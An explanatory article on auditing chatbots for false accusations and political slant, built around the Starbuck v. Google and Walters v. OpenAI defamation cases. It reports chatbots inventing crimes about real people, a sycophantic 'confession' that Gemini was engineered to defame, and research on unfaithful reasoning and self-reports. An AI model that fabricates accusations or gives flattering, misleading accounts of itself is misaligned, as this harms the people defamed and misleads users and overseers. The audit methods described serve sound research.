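effective number of observations = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers about each person, and ρ (rho) is how strongly answers about the same person resemble one another, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (perfect agreement). If ρ is 0.5, asking ten times about each of 40 people gives 400 answers that carry about as much information as 73 independent ones. Asking 400 times about one person gives only about as much information as two independent answers.

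The 40,726 requests in Vohra and Ravikiran's study used only 40 pairs of first and last names, five for each combination of race and gender. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about individual names.

Repeats are still useful. In the group audit, the auditors could ask about each person five times, work out the share of answers that contain a false accusation, and compare the group averages. The sample is still 400 people per group, but each person's score is more reliable.

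Repeating questions also helps when the complaint is that a chatbot singles out one politician. The auditors would ask many times about him and about each of, say, 200 comparable politicians. He is clearly unusual if the chatbot accuses him in 15% of its answers and none of the others in more than 2%, but not if it accuses 30 of the others at least as often as him.

### When a real difference has an innocent cause

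In August 2024, Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, entered his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see what it would make of his articles. Copilot described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Copilot also gave out his address and phone number (Ibrahim, 2026, *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*).

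Bernklau had reported on criminal trials for years. According to Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the abuser, the escapee and the swindler were all defendants he had written about, and Copilot had confused him with them. In the Nieman Lab article, Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains that the words most strongly associated with Bernklau's name were about the crimes he had covered. Thorne inferred this from how language models work, without access to Microsoft's data, but his explanation is convincing because the accusations match the trials.

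A comparison of 400 court reporters with 400 sports reporters might well have found a large and statistically significant gap in Copilot's errors, even if nobody at Microsoft had a grudge against court reporters. Heise pointed out that lawyers and judges could be affected in the same way. Other people and companies may be at risk because they share a name or a trade with an offender. For example, Google's search summaries confused Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, with solar firms in legal trouble.

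The same thing could explain the 15% and 6% in the invented audit if the auditors forgot to match people by their work. Suppose the first group happens to include many more former prosecutors, police officers and crime commentators:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People whose work involves crime | 120 | 30 |
| False accusations about them | 48 (40%) | 12 (40%) |
| Everyone else | 280 | 370 |
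| False accusations about them | 12 (4.3%) | 12 (3.2%) |
| Total | 60 of 400 (15%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |

Among people whose work involves crime, the two groups have identical error rates. Among the rest, the rates differ by about one point, which is not statistically significant (z = 0.7). The chatbot is dangerous for anyone whose work involves crime, whatever their party, and the first group contains more of these people.

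### Narrowing down the cause

If the gap remains after better matching, the next step is to ask other developers' models the same 800 questions. A similar gap in all of them would suggest a common cause, such as how the press writes about the two groups. If only one company's models show the gap, that would suggest something the company did caused it, possibly by accident.

Auditors can test earlier versions of a model to find when the gap began. If it appears suddenly between two versions, they can ask what changed. This is difficult with a commercial chatbot, because the company may have withdrawn the old version or corrected the answers that people complained about. Microsoft, for example, gave Copilot an automatic reply to questions about Bernklau that explains the error and says he isn't guilty. A later audit of his name would test that reply instead of the answers Copilot gave before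 the correction.

Gemma is much easier to investigate because people can download it and keep old copies. Google publishes both a base model and a post-trained version. If the base model already generates more accusations against one party, the gap probably comes from the pretraining text. If the gap appears only in the post-trained version, the example answers and ratings used in post-training are worth examining. Blackburn asked Google whether the story about her came from the training data, from later training or from how the model ran when it answered. Auditing both versions could partly answer that question without Google's help, at least for the claimed pattern.

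An audit can't show why someone made a choice. Raters might have marked down polite answers about one party because of their own politics, without any instruction from the company. An accuser would still need the company's training and instruction records to establish intent. An audit makes those records easier to request, because a lawyer can ask for only the post-training examples that mention the affected people.

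### Political slant and invented facts

People who believe that chatbots smear conservatives often point to evidence that chatbots lean left. US Vice President JD Vance has gone further and said that the people building AI will push their politics into every answer, according to *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026), a column that attacks the claim. There is good evidence of a lean, but its size and even its direction depend on how researchers measure it.

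For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived.

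In June 2026, the Washington Post ran a test modelled on that research (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often, on average.

The political lean can disappear when the task becomes more concrete. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss election candidates fill in, and the models' answers were closest to those of centre-left and centrist politicians. Chinese and Western models gave similar answers, which makes it hard to blame any one company's politics. Barmettler then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The eight that usually answered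 agreed most with centrist and centre-right parties. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, opposing progressive and conservative proposals about equally.

A Swedish study also found most models near the political centre. Researchers had six models write more than 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, on 107 political issues. The texts didn't consistently favour any party in parliament, but Grok's differed from the rest on migration, crime and gender, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

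These studies measured which side an answer favours, not how often a model invents facts about people. An argument for a higher minimum wage can lean left without containing a false statement, while the story about Blackburn and the state trooper is false whatever the reader's politics. A model with a strong slant might invent crimes about members of both parties equally often, and a model that gives balanced answers might invent more about one party's members because its training data contained less about them. A model trained on hostile text about a group might also invent hostile claims about it, so slant is a reason to run the audit but can't replace its result.

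Both sides have confused political bias with false claims about a person. When Starbuck sued over false claims about himself, Google spokesperson José Castañeda replied that an independent study had found Google's model to be "the least biased LLM", according to PPC Land (2025). Castañeda didn't name the study. The Polarization Research Lab's findings would fit his description, but they are about political opinions and don't resolve a complaint about an invented crime.

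Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, made the opposite mistake in July 2025 when he threatened four companies with legal action because their chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank five presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Bailey calling these "deeply misleading answers to a straightforward historical question". But a ranking from best to worst is an opinion, which can't be checked against a record.

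A chatbot could treat two parties very differently without inventing anything, by leaving out real scandals on one side. Auditors who count only false accusations would miss this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) examined which crimes and other accusations models mention when they describe political figures. It counted an omission as "soft censorship" when a model left out something that 80% of the models mentioned. These omissions varied with the model, the language and the politician's birthplace.

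### Leading questions

Castañeda also said in response to Starbuck that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading". That's true, and two tests from the 2026 midterms show that wording can matter a lot. In the first, researchers asked models which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In the second, the Algorithms+Elections Project asked for voting advice through people's own ChatGPT accounts without forcing a choice, and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The first test used the API and the second the consumer product, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but the forced answers are a poor guide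 to what most voters saw.

Asking a leading question about only one side ruins the evidence of targeting. For example, asking whether Republicans have committed crimes but what Democrats have achieved in office would make almost any chatbot look biased. The evidence is also weak if the question states the falsehood as fact or tells the model to argue for it. The Swedish researchers found that models largely complied when asked to argue for or against a proposal.

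Selective reporting is harder to spot. If a chatbot has a 2% chance of inventing a crime each time, someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one invented crime to screenshot. A follow-up question can also turn one error into two. If the chatbot told Blackburn's staff the false story about Starbuck and they then asked, in the same conversation, whether she had defended him, the second falsehood built on the first, and an auditor shouldn't count them separately.

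None of this excuses Gemma's answer about Blackburn. "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" is a loaded question, but it doesn't assert that an accusation exists. A voter who had heard a rumour might ask it, and "no" would have been a correct answer. The model added the state trooper, the prescription drugs and the links to news reports. Bernklau's case shows that a chatbot can produce equally serious accusations from only a name and a place.

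In her second letter, on 19 November, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, didn't invent an accusation when someone asked it the same question. She took this as proof that the harm resulted from Google's choices about design and release. One good answer can't prove that much, and safeguards in a chatbot that Google runs itself may not be available in a small model that people download. But it does show that the question didn't make a false answer inevitable, and it gives Google a specific difference between the two models to explain.

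An audit can include leading questions as long as the auditors ask them about everyone. After the neutral question, they could start a new conversation and ask whether each of the 800 politicians has ever been accused of a serious crime, then report the two sets of results separately. If the rate of false accusations rises from 1% to 15% in both groups, the chatbot isn't targeting either party. But it is failing on a question the public can be expected to ask, and the developer could have discovered this with the same test.

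## Weighing a chatbot's own statement that it was built to lie

An audit can show that a chatbot falsely accuses one group more often than another, but not that anyone intended it to. Robby Starbuck, a conservative commentator who is suing Google, has what seems to be direct evidence of intent. He alleges that when a user questioned Gemini about its false answers, it replied that Google had deliberately built it to damage people like Starbuck.

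In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the case proceed and declined to disregard this reply. She decided only that Starbuck might be able to prove his case, not that the reply was true.

### The 22 answers

Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Google of spreading falsehoods about him for nearly two years. The trouble began in December 2023, when Bard, Google's first public chatbot, linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and cited articles, videos and books that didn't exist. Google merged Bard into Gemini two months later. Starbuck is asking for $15 million, according to Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025).

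In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) lists the 22 answers Starbuck is suing over. They date from 14 August to 17 October 2025, so none came from Bard. Nine concern sexual misconduct or assault, including one about a career in adult films that he never had. Four concern abuse, neglect or stalking, four put him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and four give him a criminal record. The remaining answer was that he falsely claimed to have served in the military. Google doesn't contend that any of this is true.

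Starbuck attributes at least 14 of the answers to Gemma and six to Gemini. The details differed between answers. On 21 August, Gemma generated a claim that a woman had come forward in November 2023 to accuse him of abusing her in a youth group. Five days later, Gemini generated a claim that a different woman had come forward in November 2023 to accuse him of rape after a concert.

Shifting details like these suggest guessing and count against the idea that someone planted a particular story. But the theme hardly varied, and both models repeatedly mentioned the same non-existent *Rolling Stone* article. The details could also have shifted if a developer had built in a general hostility to Starbuck and left the model to make up the specifics.

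The alleged confession dates from 9 September 2025. Gemini first described a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. It then called this a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and rejected the words "bug" and "hallucination". It wrote that "approximately 2,843,917" users had received false and defamatory information about him, and that Google had ignored its attempts to report the problem. It later described Google's "primary motivation" as silencing a critic.

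### The warnings

Starbuck also alleges that he and his lawyers warned Google repeatedly before the first of the 22 answers.

| Date | Warning | Who seems to have received it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | A post on X tagging Google, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean, followed by an email | Carla Sonnenberg, an employee who contacted Starbuck that day and knew two engineers working on Bard and Gemini |
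| 22 February 2024 | A second post on X, also tagging Jack Krawczyk, a senior director working on Bard | Krawczyk, who then followed Starbuck on X |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Letters from Starbuck's lawyers | Google's legal support team, which confirmed receipt |

Sonnenberg wrote to him on 24 February 2024 that she had tried to help and had resigned the day before. Her email suggests that either the complaint went no further than her or someone with more authority decided not to act on it. The email doesn't show which happened, and the two possibilities have very different implications for Google.

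The lawyers' letters are probably the most important warnings, but neither side gave the judge copies. If the letters were only about Richard Spencer, they wouldn't show that anyone at Google knew about the rape accusations. The first five answers in the lawsuit came two days after the second letter, which left little time for a fix, but the last answer came more than two months after it.

### Google's reply

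On 17 November 2025, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Starbuck had purposely misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and hadn't named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

A statement is defamatory only if someone other than its subject receives it. If Starbuck typed all the questions himself, nobody else read the answers. Google therefore wanted to know who typed the questions and whether they were leading. According to Mind Matters, Google argued that if Starbuck had elicited the answers, that would "foreclose any claim for defamation".

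Starbuck's own account gives Google some reason to ask how users prompted the claims about him. Gemma produced the figure "at least 8 women" after a user asked how many victims he had, which assumes there were some. But he also says that when a woman's mothers' group was deciding whether to support his business causes, one member looked up a Google AI "biography" of him and found assault allegations. If so, that member was using the product as an ordinary customer would.

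Google also relied on its disclaimers, which warn users that answers may be wrong. And it pointed out that most of Starbuck's complaint is about how unreliable Google's AI is when describing him, yet he wants the court to believe the same AI about its purpose and its user count.

Google's public reply was weaker. A spokesperson said that most of the claims related to Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. That can't explain 22 answers from 2025. Some later coverage, such as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), also blurred the difference between the Bard claims and the 2025 answers by describing the case as one about Bard.

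### Why the judge let the case proceed

A motion to dismiss comes before the parties have to exchange documents or question witnesses. The judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a valid claim. In Delaware, the claim only has to be possible, not probable. Federal courts require somewhat more, and *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive.

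Adams applied this standard to the user count. She thought it was at least possible that Google's AI tracks the people it answers, that it had counted them correctly, and that Starbuck hadn't manipulated it into giving the figure. If so, she could infer that some of the 2.8 million users had received some of the 22 answers. The two people who had approached Starbuck in person also helped his case at this stage. His lawyer conceded that Google would eventually be entitled to their names and testimony, and that this might be a problem.

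She treated the confession in the same way. The AI might be able to review its own programming, so it might have known, and accurately reported, that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck. "Sensational as that theory may be," she wrote, she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Google had asked her to assume that manipulative prompts produced the confession, but at this stage she had to draw reasonable inferences in Starbuck's favour.

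Google's disclaimers failed for a similar reason. They weren't part of the complaint, and Adams couldn't tell their wording in 2025, how prominent they were, or who had seen them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which Google cited, a Georgia court ruled for the developer only after the parties had gathered evidence.

One of her supporting points is less convincing. She noted that Google's AI invents sources, and that courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. But a journalist who invents a source knows it, whereas a language model can invent one without any person knowing, and models do this on all sorts of subjects.

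Adams found that Starbuck's fear of attacks on himself and his family was enough to allege harm. She denied Google's motion in full but stressed that she wasn't endorsing any of his allegations. No later decision was known as of early December 2026. Nobody has proved that Google engineered a bias against him, or that 2.8 million people read falsehoods about him.

### Whose state of mind counts

Both sides agree, for now, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is much harder than showing that a claim is possible. He must also prove that particular people acted with actual malice. Adams quotes the rule that, when the defendant is an institution, the state of mind must be "brought home" to whoever was responsible for the publication.

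The rule goes back to *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had published an advertisement containing errors that its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the files didn't show the newspaper knew the advertisement was false, because that would require the people responsible for publishing it to have known.

It is fairly easy to say who publishes an advertisement, because somebody accepts it, but nobody at a chatbot company sees an answer before the user does. Google argued that warnings to its legal department didn't count unless they reached the engineers responsible for the outputs. Adams replied that creating and managing such tools is a team effort, and that she couldn't yet exclude the lawyers from the team. Starbuck will probably still need records showing who read the letters, whether they believed them, and whether they had the authority and the means to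 correct the answers.

Gemini's own "knowledge" doesn't show that Google acted with malice. When Robby Starbuck sued Google, Eugene Volokh, a law professor who writes about AI and defamation, called the chatbot's admissions "red herrings" because its statements aren't evidence of what the facts or the law are. The relevant malice would be Google's and not the AI's, he wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. But he thought it might be enough to show actual malice if Starbuck could prove that Google kept publishing the falsehoods after its executives and lawyers knew about them.

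Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies the confession as the unusual part of the suit and repeats the judge's word "sensational" for this way of proving actual malice. Calvert asks in the subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker". An employee who rats out an employer has usually seen or heard something, so how could Gemini have learned what it supposedly revealed?

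### What a chatbot could have known

A language model can draw on patterns it learned in training and on its input, which includes the conversation, the system prompt and any results from a connected search tool or database. It doesn't normally have a record of how its developer trained it, because training examples don't come with notes explaining why someone chose them or what the managers hoped to achieve.

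It helps to take the confession apart, because each claim would have needed a different source.

| What Gemini's answers claimed | What the model would have needed |
|---|---|
| It tends to fabricate information about Starbuck | Its earlier false answers in the same conversation, or some ability to describe its own habits |
| Google engineered the bias deliberately | Instructions in the system prompt, or information about why Google chose its training examples |
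| Google wanted to silence a critic | Knowledge of what executives thought or discussed |
| About 2,843,917 users received falsehoods | Access to logs of other people's conversations |
| Google ignored its attempts to report the problem | A way to contact Google, and a record of having used it |

The first claim in the table is quite believable. If a user has just shown that several answers are false, the model can describe a tendency to fabricate by summarising the conversation. The claims below it require information from outside the conversation.

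A model can be a good source on its system prompt, as Grok was on the instruction protecting Musk and Trump. But Starbuck doesn't allege that Gemini quoted an instruction about him. A general story about biased executives could easily have come from public text, since conservatives have accused Google of bias for years and Starbuck was posting about Bard in 2023.

The user count has problems of its own. To produce it, someone would have to search the logs for every conversation about Starbuck and decide which answers were false and defamatory. Gemini gave the number with its September confession, but Starbuck also presents it as the total on the day he sued, six weeks later. A live count should have risen if the falsehoods were still spreading. It is also suspiciously large. In May 2025 Google reported more than 400 million monthly users for the Gemini app, so 2.84 million would be about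 one in every 140. (The total number of users over two years would be higher, so this is only a rough check.)

Gemma's users are even harder to count. As Blackburn complained to Google, developers run copies of it on platforms the company doesn't control, so Google may have no record of the text those copies generated.

The complaint itself contains a test of whether Google's chatbots give reliable information about Google. In 2023, Starbuck asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. Bard replied that it had, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised to him. He alleges that Google did neither.

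### Experiments on self-knowledge

Researchers can check a model's statements about itself when they know the right answer independently, either from examining its internal calculations or because they trained the behaviour into the model.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals estimated the total, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was fluent but wrong, even though nobody had any reason to mislead. The model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and had learned to do arithmetic separately.

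A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) found some real self-knowledge in Claude. Lindsey recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. That is impressive because the only evidence was in the model's internal activity, but the model usually missed it.

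Another of Lindsey's experiments, closer to the Starbuck case, shows that a model can claim an intention it never had. The researchers put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to write that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal activity, it tended to accept the word as intentional and make up a reason for it.

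The best support for Adams's "possible" comes from Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They trained GPT-4o on examples of choosing risky options, without describing the choices as risky. The model then described itself as inclined to take risks. A model they trained to write insecure code similarly described its code as insecure. If Google had trained Gemini to disparage conservatives, Gemini might therefore be able to report that it tends to disparage them. That report still wouldn't show whether the tendency came from a plan, careless raters or hostile articles in the training text, because any of these could produce the same habit.

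Developers can make models better at admitting misbehaviour. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answers with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. These confessions were about what the model had just done, which it could check against the conversation, whereas Starbuck's conversation with Gemini didn't contain Google's reasons for building it.

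### Confessing because the user expects it

Gemini's answers came after a user challenged it, and chatbots often back down when challenged. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked models factual questions and then told them the answer didn't seem right. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

Later models still did this, though less dramatically. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini responded when users' rebuttals challenged their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models moved towards the rebuttal in about 58% of cases, and Gemini did so most often, at 62%. Often this corrected a mistake, but in about 15% of cases a model replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

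Neither study asked a model to accuse its maker, and *SycEval* tested an older version of Gemini than the one that Starbuck's user questioned. They still show why the exact prompts matter, since a user who has spent an hour accusing a chatbot of political bias has already given it the content of its confession.

The value of a confession as evidence depends on how often the model would make it anyway:

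weight of a confession = chance of confessing if the accusation is true ÷ chance of confessing if it is false

Suppose a model outputs a confession 80% of the time when an accusation of deliberate bias is true and 76% of the time when it is false. A confession then multiplies the odds that the accusation is true by 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of deliberate bias before reading the confession should put it at about 5.2% afterwards. If the model output a confession for only 1% of false accusations, the same confession would raise the 5% to about 81%.

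### Asking for the opposite confession

Anyone with access to the chatbot can estimate how readily it makes false confessions. If the original prompt was "Admit that Google built you to damage Robby Starbuck because its executives oppose his politics," the tester can write an equally leading opposite, such as "Admit that Google built you to protect Robby Starbuck because its executives share his politics." At least one of those accusations must be false, so a chatbot that admits to both has made at least one false confession.

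The tester should run each prompt perhaps 50 times, each time in a new conversation. If the model confesses 40 times to damaging him and 38 times to protecting him, it is mostly agreeing with whoever is asking. If the original confession came at the end of a long conversation, the tester should repeat the whole conversation with the accusation reversed, because the earlier messages may have done much to prompt the confession.

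A lopsided result, such as 40 confessions against two, would be more interesting but could still have an innocent cause. Public complaints that Google is biased against conservatives are much more common than complaints that it protects them, so the training text contains more material resembling the first confession. A useful follow-up is to ask other companies' chatbots whether Google built Gemini to defame Starbuck. Those chatbots have no inside information about Google, so if they agree as often as Gemini does, Gemini's agreement isn't evidence that it has any.

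The tester can check the user count the same way, by asking for it in 20 separate conversations and then asking how many users received falsehoods about someone who doesn't exist. If the number changes every time, or the model gives a precise count for the invented person, that would show it is making the figures up. If the model gave 2,843,917 in every conversation, that would need explaining.

These tests have to be run on the right version of the model. Starbuck's lawyers can now ask for a saved copy of the September 2025 version of Gemini and its system prompt.

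Detectives who doubt a confession check whether it contains a detail that only someone involved could have known. The closest thing to such a detail in Gemini's statement is its user count, which Google should be able to check against its logs, at least for conversations on its own services. If the logs show that about 2.84 million people received falsehoods about Starbuck, the model somehow had access to internal records, and the rest of its statement would deserve serious attention. If they show only a few thousand, the model probably made up the number, and only training records, system prompts and internal emails could still support its claims about Google's motives.

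## Finding out what the developer knew and what it told the public

A chatbot's account of why its developer built it is unreliable, so an accuser needs records that people made. An accuser can easily show that a developer knew its chatbot sometimes invents things, because developers say so in public. But a public figure suing for defamation in the United States usually has to prove that somebody at the company knew about the particular false statement, which is much harder.

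### Knowing that errors happen

Suppose a chatbot gives ten million answers about real people in a year, and the company's tests suggest that 20,000 of those answers will falsely accuse somebody of a crime. The company can be practically certain that its chatbot will make thousands of false accusations. But it doesn't know which answers will contain them, and any one answer has a 0.2% chance of doing so.

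Like a newspaper editor, a developer can expect some errors without knowing that a particular statement is wrong. An editor knows her paper will print errors this year, but that doesn't mean she knew this morning's front page was wrong. Recklessness in defamation law means being aware that the statement in question is probably false, so a public figure can't prove it by showing only that the company expected some errors.

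### The invented embezzlement case

An American court applied this distinction to a chatbot in *Walters v. OpenAI*. On 3 May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation, which is a gun-rights group.

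OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Riehl's exchanges with ChatGPT. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and entered a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. When he entered the link again, it produced a summary anyway, in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled money from the foundation. On his third attempt, it identified the treasurer as Mark Walters.

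Walters is a nationally syndicated radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement, but ChatGPT generated the text of a complaint against him, with a case number that belonged to an unrelated lawsuit. Riehl phoned the foundation's head, who told him it was made up, and Riehl published nothing. The next day, Riehl and Walters each entered the same questions word for word, and ChatGPT didn't repeat the claim, which is what one would expect if it was a guess rather than a planted story.

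Walters sued a month later, without first telling OpenAI about the error. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each of which would have been enough to decide the case.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was September 2021, long before the lawsuit. A line below the text box warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also seen it produce fictional answers before.

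Whether Riehl believed the story at the time is less clear than most accounts suggest. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes his testimony that the answers were "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Cason found that Riehl knew within about an hour and a half that the claim was false. But he had the real complaint and could phone the supposed accuser, two advantages that most people who ask a chatbot about a stranger lack.

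Her second ground was that Walters had not shown fault, either actual malice or negligence. The third was that he had no damages to recover. He testified that the answer did not harm him, and he never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a defamation plaintiff can get punitive damages.

### How the judge treated OpenAI's knowledge

Walters argued that OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT invents facts was enough to prove actual malice. He cited the company's warnings and a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who starts every story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He also objected to OpenAI's argument that he had to identify a person who knew the answer was false. Because OpenAI had conceded that nobody could check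 every answer before users saw it, he argued, this requirement would let the company release a machine that defames people and never be liable.

Cason disagreed. She found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In her view, the possibility of a mistake wasn't the same as awareness that "the specific challenged output itself" was probably wrong.

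On negligence, Walters's lawyer argued that "a prudent man would take care not to unleash a system" that makes up false statements about people, ABA Journal reported. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every error however careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Cason concluded that OpenAI had "exercised reasonable care", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

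The case was so weak that it settles less than its fame suggests, as Goldman argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Goldman also finds some of the ruling's implications doubtful, including that a company disproves actual malice simply by taking steps against hallucination. That can't be right as a general rule, because a company could spend heavily on accuracy and still ignore a letter proving that one statement is false. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind courts in other states or countries. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, asks whether an English court that reached the same result would do so for the same reasons.

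A company may also know that a particular kind of answer is usually false. This knowledge falls between general and specific, and Walters never tried to prove it. Suppose that 30,000 of the ten million answers in the earlier example accuse someone of a crime, and 20,000 of those accusations are false. A manager who has seen those figures knows that any given accusation from the chatbot is probably false, even without reading it.

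Riehl's conversation may have been an example. He asked ChatGPT to summarize a document it couldn't open, so the summary couldn't have been based on the document. If OpenAI's tests had shown that ChatGPT almost always invented the contents of such documents, Walters could have argued that the company knew the summary would probably be false. A court might still require that OpenAI knew about the individual statement, but the case would be much closer than the one Cason decided.

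### Records that bear on knowledge

The ranking below is for an accuser who wants to show that a company knew one particular statement was false. If the accusation is instead that the company was reckless about the product as a whole, test results and messages about trade-offs would matter most, because together they can show that the company knew of a danger and decided to accept it.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
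|---|---|---|
| 1. Warnings and the response to them | That someone received notice of this statement on a certain date, and what the company did next | That anyone knew earlier, or that the person who read the warning believed it |
| 2. Messages about trade-offs | Why the company accepted a risk, and what it hoped to gain or save | Awareness of one false statement, unless a message mentions it |
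| 3. Internal policies | Which answers the company decided to allow, and who approved them | How often the chatbot gives such answers, or that anyone wanted it to |
| 4. Test results before release | How often the company expected a certain kind of error | That anyone foresaw this statement, or what tests the company never ran would have found |
| 5. Testimony of former staff | Who read a report, and what managers said in meetings without minutes | Very much without documents to support it, since memories fade and some former employees hold grudges |

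Warnings are the first evidence to check because they can turn a developer's general knowledge that its model makes errors into knowledge of a specific error. A good warning quotes the false answer, gives the date and the product, and encloses proof. It also needs to reach someone who can act on it, which is why Google disputes whether Starbuck's letters to its legal department count. Walters sent no warning. He complained in his brief that, even after he sued, OpenAI wouldn't say whether it had taken specific measures to stop the claim from recurring. That might have helped him if ChatGPT had repeated the claim.

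An internal message about trade-offs can be very damaging, as leaked documents about advertising on Facebook and Instagram show. The Reuters reports collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* describe a February 2025 document from Meta, which owns both platforms. It barred the team vetting suspicious advertisers from any action that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue. "We have specific revenue guardrails," a manager wrote. Another document estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost.

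These documents are about advertisements, but a similar message from a chatbot developer, weighing false accusations against lost users, would be strong evidence of recklessness. Leaks are often incomplete, though. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. A court could test that by ordering Meta to produce the rest of the messages.

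Test results rank lower because they usually report rates and not individual statements. If an obvious test is missing, a former employee may be able to explain why, for example by testifying that a manager cancelled it.

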